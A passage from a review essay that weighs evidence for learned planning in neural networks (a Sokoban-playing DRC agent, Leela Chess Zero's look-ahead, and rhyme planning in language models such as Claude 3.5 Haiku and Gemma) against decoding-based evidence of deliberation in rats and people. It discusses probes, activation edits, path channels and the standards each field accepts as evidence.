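Bush and colleagues built levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. In one type, the character had to walk to the part of the board that held all the boxes and targets. In the other, three boxes stood next to their targets and the fourth could reach its target by two routes. Rotating and reflecting the 25 designs of each type gave 200 levels.

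Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every step, the experimenters added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction that led into the long route, until the character or box had set off that way. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

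| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's path, probe direction | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Character's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe direction | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits to the character's path were surprisingly successful, though their success varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the third layer. Such successes are likely in a level with only two solutions, because an edit that just disrupts the short path may leave the long one as the only way through. The third-layer box edits are better evidence, since random directions almost never had the same effect there.

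In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edit specified a direction only at the start of the long route, yet after four steps the decoded plan followed that route. The network seems to have filled in the rest. We would expect this if the edited squares feed into a process that builds routes, and it would be harder to explain if each edit only triggered one move.

### A readable path with little measured effect

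Taufeeque and colleagues took on a harder task, using difficult levels from the standard collection and trying to change the direction of a single move by editing only the square where the box or character stood. Box-direction edits worked in 49.3 percent of 24,000 cases.

Some failures may have had a good reason. The agent seemed not to follow an edit that would push a box against a wall from which it could never return. The researchers therefore also calculated a best-case figure, for which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a blunder. It was 82.5 percent. But three attempts succeed more often than one in any case. If each worked independently 49.3 percent of the time, at least one would work in

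$$1 - (1 - 0.493)^3 \approx 0.87$$

or 87 percent of cases. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the agent was rejecting bad pushes.

Edits to the character's direction worked in only 7.1 percent of cases on average and 20.7 percent at best, although the probe used to make them predicted the character's directions with an F1 of 72.3 percent. A probe for which box the agent would push next had a higher F1, 74.2 percent, but edits made with it worked in 5.5 percent of cases. Someone who saw only the probe scores would probably have concluded that the network uses all of these quantities to choose its moves.

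One explanation is that the character's path is a by-product of the plan for the boxes. To push a box right, the character must stand on its left, so the box plan largely determines where the character goes. The network could work out the path from the box plan and store it without using it again.

The edit may also have been too local, since it changed one square while the neighbouring squares still held the old path. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that such contradictions made the network malfunction. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. Stronger edits did not help, because a large $\alpha$ made the agent act at random.

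The results of Bush and colleagues also suggest that the network's representation of the character's path has some influence. Their edits to it succeeded in up to 98.8 percent of cases, on levels where the character first had to walk some distance without pushing anything. They also edited several squares and kept applying the edits. The two groups measured different things, and the low figure may be due more to making single edits during ordinary play than to the representation itself.

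### Channels that carry the plan

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's hidden state without probes. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that 59 held parts of the plan. They call these path channels. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means a box there will later be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the network can store both a push to the right across a square and a later push down from the same square.

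The researchers could then tell from the network's filters, or kernels, how it builds a plan. Some filters mark the first few squares of a route beside each box and each target. Others extend the route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The filters that extend a route straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

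The values become negative at a wall. The same filters then carry the negative values back along the route and erase its last part, which lets another branch grow. When two directions compete for the same square in the short-term channels, each inhibits the other and the stronger one wins. The extension filters thus encode where a move leads, which is part of a model of the game that nobody gave the network.

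To test their classification, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier updates and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of medium-difficulty levels that the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Part of that difference could come from the number of channels erased, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3 percent.

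The experimenters also tested pruning more specifically. In one large level, a route growing backward from the target turned right and ran into a wall. Negative values spread back from the wall, the route retracted, and a different branch reached the box. When the experimenters made the values at the wall positive, the route went straight through the wall and the network never found the correct plan. They repeated this edit in 512 levels at moments when a piece of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. The edit kept the piece from fading in 85.1 percent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 percent in the short-term ones.

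This is close to the experiment that would best reveal planning, which would change only the distant part of a route and leave the first push alone. It shows that an obstacle far along a route can alter the plan. However, the test on 512 levels measured the plan at the neighbouring square, not the agent's next move, so it doesn't show how often a distant obstacle determines what the agent does.

The study also produced better tools for editing. Changing the box channels directly altered the agent's move in 86.3 percent of cases, little more than the 82.5 percent achieved with the probe. For the character's direction, the figure rose from 20.7 to 53.2 percent. (Both are best-case figures, but the direct edits were apparently made on easier levels, so the comparison is approximate.)

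The two-number example shows how an edit based on a probe can fail. Suppose that the network turns right when the first number exceeds 3, and that the second number usually rises with the first but has no effect on the turn. A probe with weights $(3, 4)$ would predict turns well, but its edit changes the second number more than the first. The state $(2.2, 1.6)$ meets the probe's target, yet the network still doesn't turn. Setting $\alpha$ to 20 would give about $(3.04, 2.72)$, which is just enough to make the network turn, but it also changes the second number a lot, and some other part of the network may depend on that number. An experimenter who knew which number mattered could raise it to 3.1 and leave the other alone.

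According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the problem was that the probes gave weight to channels merely correlated with the path channels, as well as to the path channels themselves. The remaining failures probably have another cause. The channels for the character's movement matter only when the character isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. If the character had been pushing a box on 45 percent of the tested moves, even perfect edits could not have worked on more than 55 percent.

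The original result of 7.1 percent was therefore a poor measure of what the network uses. A failed edit counts against causal use only if we have independent reason to think it changed the right activity at a time when that activity could affect what the network does.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to fix a weakness. The network could solve zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger ones, however long it was given to think, because the plan faded as it got longer. When they multiplied the weights of the filters that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved these levels on boards up to 25 squares wide. They found similar channels and filters in four other networks trained from different starting points. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

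### Does the DRC agent search?

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's procedure as a parallel bidirectional search with evaluation, in which the agent extends several routes at the same time and abandons blocked ones. Taufeeque and colleagues at first doubted that the agent searches, because they had found no sign that the network held competing plans at once and compared their values. They had also found only a weak relation between the agent's thinking time and the amount of work A\* does.

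The path-channel study weakens the first of these objections. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the channels contained both routes at the first move, and the slightly stronger one then suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. So the network can represent alternatives at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

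It is less clear what the mechanism compares. Taufeeque and colleagues now think that the activation of a path channel works somewhat like a value, since targets contribute positive activation and obstacles contribute negative activation. But it doesn't measure the length of a route. In one test, they started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one. The choice depended on which route connected first and most strongly. The network normally chooses short routes only because they take fewer updates to complete.

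Whether this counts as search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The network produces several partial plans, eliminates those that run into obstacles and selects one, which satisfies a loose definition. A stricter definition, such as the one Taufeeque and colleagues started from, requires selecting the plan with the best predicted outcome. To meet it, the network would have to respond to differences between routes that both reach the target. An experimenter could draw two such routes that take the same number of updates to complete, but make one of them leave another box stuck. If the network consistently rejected the route that left the box stuck, it would be comparing outcomes as well as checking which route is open.

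### Looking ahead in chess

The DRC agent carries its plan from one move to the next, but the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, has no such memory. The program normally combines this network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares.

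Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move of a solution is the starting player's second turn. They used activation patching to find out which squares mattered. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the activity at one square from the second run into the first. They chose alterations that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid features that a simple heuristic would pick up.

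If $P$ is the probability the network gives to the correct first move, the log odds of that move are $\ln(P/(1-P))$. Patching the square where the piece would land on the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

They then looked at attention between squares. One number in a part of the twelfth layer controls how much information flows from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 numbers in that part to zero. Information about a later move was evidently influencing the choice of an earlier one.

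This is good causal evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, and their puzzles have one clearly best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, where the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit. It also found some evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. How much a future square mattered depended strongly on the type of puzzle.

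Look-ahead can also influence the network without determining its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, decoded the move that each layer would have chosen and found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was still intact in these puzzles. Removing the same attention number again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. The later layers tended to favour a quieter, safer move.

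Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activity near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the solution. That is plausible, but most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, so almost any change that made the network play more aggressively might have helped. On a general set of puzzles, the network with the same edit also solved 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no correct answer from an earlier layer to restore.

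Rats could show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues recorded hippocampal sequences that covered both arms, whether the rat then chose correctly or not. A rat might represent the correct arm, and even use that representation, but still choose the other arm out of habit.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, chooses a couplet's rhyme early and writes toward it, rather than choosing only when it reaches the end of the second line. Jacopin (2026) summarizes the experiment in *Planning or Improvisation?*. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before the model wrote any of the second line, activity patterns associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were present at the newline token, which marks the line break.

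Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these patterns and added one for "green", which changed the ending only when they did it at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the pattern for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found such patterns in only about half the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

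Later work suggests that this is far from universal. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline could predict the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet that rhymed differently. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples, but they tested only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across the pairs. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect.

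Changing the activity at the last word of the first line did affect those two models. They apparently kept using information from that word, so the information at the newline was readable but unnecessary. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the newline around the thirtieth layer, mostly through five attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens. *What's the plan?* (2026) also found that edits at the last word worked in every model tested, while edits at the newline worked only in some.

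Even in Gemma, the newline may hold a constraint instead of a plan. If it stores only that the line must end in "-ight", the model could still improvise every word until it needs a rhyme. The same doubt applies to the cells that fire on the stem of Tang and colleagues' maze, which may signal only "go left next".

A model that plans the rhyme should also choose the words before it to fit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Qwen-3 models. In those with 8 to 14 billion parameters, editing the rhyme patterns changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. But when the researchers gave the altered lead-up words back to the model without the edit, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. They take this as a sign that the models do little to prepare the line for its ending. The test is not entirely fair, since the unedited model still had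 the first line in its input, which favored the original rhyme.

### Edits that create their own effects

An edit can have a large and repeatable effect on behaviour through a route that the network never normally uses. For example, a network might turn right whenever $a + b$ is greater than 2, where $a$ depends on the board and $b$ is always 0 in normal play. Setting $b$ to 3 would make it turn right on almost any board.

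Jacopin's experiments on four small language models show how the effect of an edit could be mistaken for evidence of planning. He edited rhyme patterns at each position in a poem whose last word was missing. The edits worked at only one position, which looks like the result from Claude, but in nearly every case it was the last position before the missing word, where an edit can act almost directly on the output. The patterns he edited were not active there beforehand. Random patterns also had most of their effect at that position, so the position is weak evidence of where the model selects the word.

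The size of the effect was more informative. In the two best cases, Jacopin's edits raised the probability of the chosen word to 0.48 and 0.85, while random patterns never raised the probability of their own words above 0.003. The edits were therefore specific to the chosen word, but they could still have only forced the next word.

To check, Jacopin edited the newline and let the models write the whole last line. In one set of 720 lines, the added word appeared at the very beginning of 703 of them, and the rhyme at the end did not change. Counting only how often the word appeared would have made the edit look highly successful.

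He had looked for patterns that promote particular words, so he might have missed a plan stored in another form. As a last test, he copied in all of the activity at the newline from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. This makes a plan at the newline unlikely in these models, but it is not evidence about larger ones.

In Sokoban, the most successful edits are poor evidence of planning because they changed channels of the DRC agent that represent only the next move and pass it to the output. These edits controlled the agent 99.7 percent of the time. Editing the box channels controlled it 86.3 percent of the time, but this is better evidence because those channels represent moves that are still far away.

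Copying activity from a real run, as in the chess experiments, reduces the risk of creating an artificial signal, because the network itself produced each copied value. The combination of values may still be one that the network would not produce, since a square could hold activity from one board while its neighbours hold activity from another.

Failed edits can also help show whether the network plans. If an edit simply forces a push, it should work equally well whether or not the push would leave a box stuck. If the box channels hold a plan whose consequences the network checks, edits that would leave a box stuck should fail more often. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed such failures, but their best-case figure doesn't separate them from ordinary ones. Comparing success rates for the two kinds of push, with edits of the same strength, would show whether the network had assessed where the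 new plan would lead.

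## What each field accepts as evidence of planning

A probe could decode the DRC agent's walking path far more reliably than editing that path could change the agent's moves. A path decoded from a rat's place cells may likewise play no part in the rat's choice, so both fields have had to decide how strongly a decoded future path counts as evidence of planning.

### Readable information and used information

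Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticize the decoder's dictum, the inference that if experimenters can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. The inference has a reasonable basis, because most decoders are linear and a neuron also takes a weighted sum of its inputs. In principle, another neuron could therefore read whatever a linear decoder can.

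A linear decoder will use any difference between two conditions, including differences that the brain ignores. In one brain-imaging study, a decoder identified visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, an area specialized for motion, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half in the primary visual cortex do. Failure to decode is also an unreliable guide to what the brain represents. Decoders could not identify from brain scans which face a macaque saw, even in areas where single-neuron recordings showed that the cells distinguished faces well.

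Brain scans blur the activity of many neurons together, which makes these errors more likely. Place-cell recordings avoid the blurring because each spike comes from one neuron whose preferred location the experimenter has measured. But another part of the brain must still use the information about the arm that the experimenter decodes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) tie representation to the function that the activity serves, so on their view a pattern that nothing uses would not represent the arm.

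A decoder can also succeed when the system stores the information in a different form. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded binary representations of numbers from their decimal features. This worked because each decimal number corresponds to one binary number. In Sokoban, a network might store only each square's distance from the nearest target. A decoder that compared neighbouring squares could turn these distances into arrows that would look like a planned route. Probes that read one square at a time could not make this comparison, which is a good reason to prefer them.

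In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) makes the same argument about artificial networks. Researchers train a probe only after the network has been trained, so nothing in the procedure connects the probe's answer to the network's output. In one study Belinkov reviews, researchers trained networks on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so knowing the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the networks' activity.

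Experiments that alter a network's activity have given mixed results. One group removed properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activity and found that the properties probes read most accurately were not always the ones the model needed. Another group used a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural to adjust a model's activity, and the model then made verbs agree with their subjects more often. So a probe sometimes finds information that the network uses, but the probe's accuracy alone does not show whether the network uses that information.

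### When the readout follows behaviour

Decoding is stronger evidence when its success varies with behaviour from one trial to the next. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a scanner had to tell shapes apart. The shape's category could be decoded from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex, which is further along the visual pathway, it could be decoded only on correct trials. This suggests that people relied on the information in the lateral occipital cortex.

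Response times allow a finer test. A linear decoder divides patterns of activity into two classes at a boundary, and the distance of a pattern $x$ from that boundary is

$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{|w|}$$

where $w$ contains the decoder's weights and $b$ is a constant. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = 0$, the pattern $(1, 0)$ lies 0.6 from the boundary and the pattern $(2, 1)$ lies 2 from it. If the brain uses something like this boundary to decide, people should respond faster to the second pattern. Two studies of how people categorize objects found this relation. In rats, the corresponding test would be whether a pause ends sooner when the decoded sweeps favour one arm more strongly.

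But even a close match with behaviour can arise without causal use. Suppose that a rat usually settles on an arm at the feeder, before it reaches the fork. Its sweeps then favour that arm 80 percent of the time and its turns follow the earlier decision 90 percent of the time, but the sweeps have no influence on the turns. The sweep and the turn will agree on

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

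or 74 percent of runs. An experimenter could check for this by comparing only runs with the same earlier decision, where the sweep should no longer help to predict the turn. Tang and colleagues' recordings offer a partial version of the check, because slower hippocampal activity on the stem already predicted the turn. If the prefrontal sequences improved on that prediction, it would be less likely that they merely echoed an earlier choice.

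Ritchie and colleagues accept that a link to behaviour strengthens the case, but they do not think it is enough. For example, activity in the primary visual cortex predicts whether people see certain illusions, although that area probably affects the experience only through later stages of processing. They would give more weight to a model that explains how the decoded pattern produces the response, as the distance from the boundary begins to do. This seems the right standard for most rat recordings, where researchers cannot yet replace the representation of one maze arm with that of another.

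### The tests side by side

| Test | Best rat result | Best network result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay when the choice is hard | Papale and colleagues saw most VTE on single laps that broke a routine | Taufeeque and colleagues found less accurate plans where pacing began | Competing habits could delay a rat, and the network may pace on levels where its moves are harder to predict |
| Benefit from delay | None that compares the same choice with and without a pause | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues raised success from 76.6 to 81.3 percent with six thinking steps | Extra steps also help networks on tasks without planning |
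| Future content readable | Johnson and Redish decoded sweeps down both arms | Bush and colleagues decoded box pushes with a macro F1 of 0.93 | Rat sweeps also enter places the rat cannot go, and a fixed policy makes future moves predictable |
| Several options represented | Kay and colleagues found the two arms on alternate theta cycles | Taufeeque and colleagues found two routes for a box before one suppressed the other | Rat sweeps alternate without a choice too, and the network result comes from specially built levels |
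| Options evaluated | Van der Meer and Redish found reward-related firing at the choice point | Taufeeque and colleagues saw negative values at a wall erase part of a route | Neither result gives each open route its own predicted outcome |
| Content predicts choice | Tang and colleagues predicted the turn from prefrontal sequences | Taufeeque and colleagues predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead | The rat may have chosen earlier, and the network figure ignores false predictions |
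| Changed content changes choice | None specific to one arm, though Joshi and colleagues impaired learning by disrupting theta | Taufeeque and colleagues changed up to 86.3 percent of moves by editing box channels | Rats need an edit that swaps the arms, and networks need a test of whether the edited plan's consequences matter |
| Success in new situations | Widloski and Foster saw replays follow new routes around moved walls | Guez and colleagues' agent solved 99 percent of new levels | A replayed route need not guide the rat, and good heuristics also work on new levels |

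The network results fit together better than the rat results because nearly all of them come from the same architecture playing the same game. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, edited channels in the same network in which they had earlier studied pacing. The rat results come from different mazes, brain regions and behaviors. Kay and colleagues' rats were running when their neural activity alternated between representing one maze arm and the other, whereas Johnson and Redish's rats had paused. To combine the rat results into one account of deliberation, we have to assume that the same process produced them all.

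The activity decoded from rats' brains also sometimes represents places behind the animal instead of places ahead. Drieu and Zugaro describe theta sequences that reach mostly ahead of the rat in some parts of a maze and mostly behind it in others. On a straight track, spikes representing places ahead were more common as rats left a reward site, and spikes representing places behind were more common as they approached one. A study that selected only forward sequences would therefore overstate how much of this activity could serve planning.

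### Network standards applied to rats

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. Rats represent paths they have not yet taken, but the evidence that they evaluate these paths and act on them is incomplete. Nobody has matched reward-related firing to individual sweeps or swapped one arm for the other in a sweep.

The causally represented plan, the notion that Taufeeque and colleagues use, fits rats less well. It requires that a simple model can predict an agent's later action from its present activity. If an undecided rat represents left and right on alternate cycles, a single cycle will predict its turn only about half the time. The activity would fail the requirement because the rat was still considering both arms. The definition suits a plan that the agent has already adopted, so researchers who applied it to a rat would have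 to wait until the rat had decided, when the pause might already be over.

Something similar could happen in the network. When two routes for a box are equally active, a probe can predict the eventual push no better than chance. Low accuracy early in a pause may therefore mean that the network has either no plan or two competing plans. Telling these cases apart takes more than a single accuracy score. It requires a separate reading of each route, such as the path channels provide.

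### Neuroscience standards applied to networks

A neuroscientist would probably ask first how far the network result extends. Most of the evidence comes from DRC agents in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The chess network adds another game, but the best evidence from it is of look-ahead along one line of play.

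Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the DRC agent on boards larger than those it was trained on. The part of the network that turns activity into a move accepts only boards of the original size, so they replaced it with a simpler readout of the next move. On levels collected from other sources, the modified network solved 221 of 486 (45 percent) that were no larger than those in training, but only 64 of 484 (13 percent) that were larger in both dimensions. Some of the failures may come from the replacement, which agreed with the original output on only about 78 percent of moves in medium-difficulty levels. Still, the network solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training boards, so its procedure isn't tied to one board size.

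A neuroscientist would also want evidence that the network compares outcomes. The path channels can rule out a blocked route, but their activation does not decrease as a route gets longer, so it does not indicate which of two open routes would earn more reward.

Neuroscience is not consistently stricter on this point. If researchers accept the rats' reward-related firing as a sign of evaluation, they should probably accept the network's erased routes too, because in the network an experimenter could change the values at the wall and see the plan change.

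### Differences in access and in concept

Some of the disagreement only reflects what experimenters can do with each subject. They can record a network completely, copy it exactly and retrain it, and neuroscientists would do the same with a rat if they could. The lack of an equivalent edit in rats is therefore a gap in the evidence and doesn't indicate whether rats plan.

Other differences would remain even with perfect access, because the two fields are trying to rule out different alternatives to planning. Neuroscientists often contrast planning with habit, so they move the food and look at the rat's first choice afterwards. The DRC agent can see where the targets are and has usually never seen the level before, so it has no habit for that particular board. Its success there is therefore weak evidence about habit in the neuroscientist's sense.

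Network researchers worry more about learned heuristics. A rule such as "push the nearest box unless it would end in a corner" can work on thousands of new boards without predicting anything beyond the next push. Moving a target would not reveal that the agent is using such a rule, because the rule also applies to the new position. Network researchers therefore look inside the agent even when it copes well with change.

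Each field could borrow the other's test. A rat that steers by the remembered direction of the food will adjust when the food moves, as a planning rat would, although it is using a heuristic. An experimenter could detect the heuristic by putting a barrier far along the path that points most directly at the food. Researchers could train a network for a long time on one layout in which the left-hand target is always worth more, and teach it on other layouts how the board signals which target is worth more. They could then signal on the first layout that the right-hand target is now worth more. If the network still went left on the first attempt, it would have something like a rat's habit.

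### Weaker and stronger demands

*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* accepts fairly weak evidence. It proposes that VTE emerged in early mammals and treats it as a sign that an animal is considering its options. This choice is understandable, because comparing many species requires a sign that researchers can observe without electrodes. The article also reports that head turning predicts better performance in people, but in Santos-Pata and Verschure's data, the individual trials with more head turning had longer routes.

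Miles and colleagues say that VTE may be related to deliberation without being identical to it, and they value it as a behavioural measure either way. Stout and colleagues point out that researchers had assumed VTE requires the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus to interact, but no experiment had shown this. When they disrupted the connection between the two regions, rats still paused and looked both ways.

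Jensen and colleagues use their network to show that a mechanism like replay could in principle improve choices in a way consistent with human behaviour. A working example is enough to support this claim, but the claim that rats use replay this way requires evidence from rats. They also consider theta sequences potentially less relevant than replay to the trade-off between thinking and acting, because theta sequences occur mostly while the animal moves. A researcher who starts from VTE would probably consider theta sequences more relevant, since replay is rare at the fork.

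Among network researchers, Guez and colleagues accepted behavioural signs of planning, because a network that imitates a planner closely enough would be just as useful. Bush and colleagues wanted evidence from inside the network, but they call their evidence on plan formation and evaluation qualitative, and it consists largely of examples. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further and described the DRC agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, citing its planning process and the value-like activity in its path channels.

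That last claim depends on a broad definition of a goal. The agent builds routes to targets and drops blocked ones, and editing those routes changes what it does. But a system that optimizes should also choose the better of two workable plans because it is better, and the agent takes whichever route connects first. Whether this is enough depends partly on how the answer will be used. An experimenter choosing which laps to record can rely on VTE because occasional errors do little harm. A researcher who wants to predict what a network would do in an unfamiliar situation needs to know what affects its plans.

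### Would people pass?

The human studies would fail a test for planning that required experimenters to find several complete plans and a predicted value for each, and then to change the choice by editing one of those values. Jensen and colleagues relied on people's thinking times and Wimmer and colleagues on decoded paths, and neither group altered an imagined path.

Everyone still accepts that people plan, because there is other evidence. People can describe a route before they take it, and an experimenter can change what they believe about a distant part of it just by telling them. If a woman about to drive home hears that a bridge near the end of her route has closed, she may turn the other way out of the car park. Her first action has changed because of an obstacle she has not reached. The news changes her information rather than intervening directly on her brain activity, so it corresponds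 to moving a wall on a Sokoban board, not to editing the network. People's descriptions may also leave out much of what led to their choices.

A requirement to compare complete plans would also exclude the driver if she thought of only one detour, checked that it was open and took it. People who do compare options often look only a few steps ahead, and they tend to abandon a sequence that begins with a large loss, even when it would lead to the best total. The driver did not search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it, but she did plan by Bush and colleagues' definition, because she predicted where the detour would lead and acted on that prediction.

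The DRC agent is more like this driver than like a chess program that scores thousands of positions. But the driver would presumably also reject an open detour that took three hours, even if it was the first one she thought of. It is less clear that the agent would reject an open route that left another box stuck.
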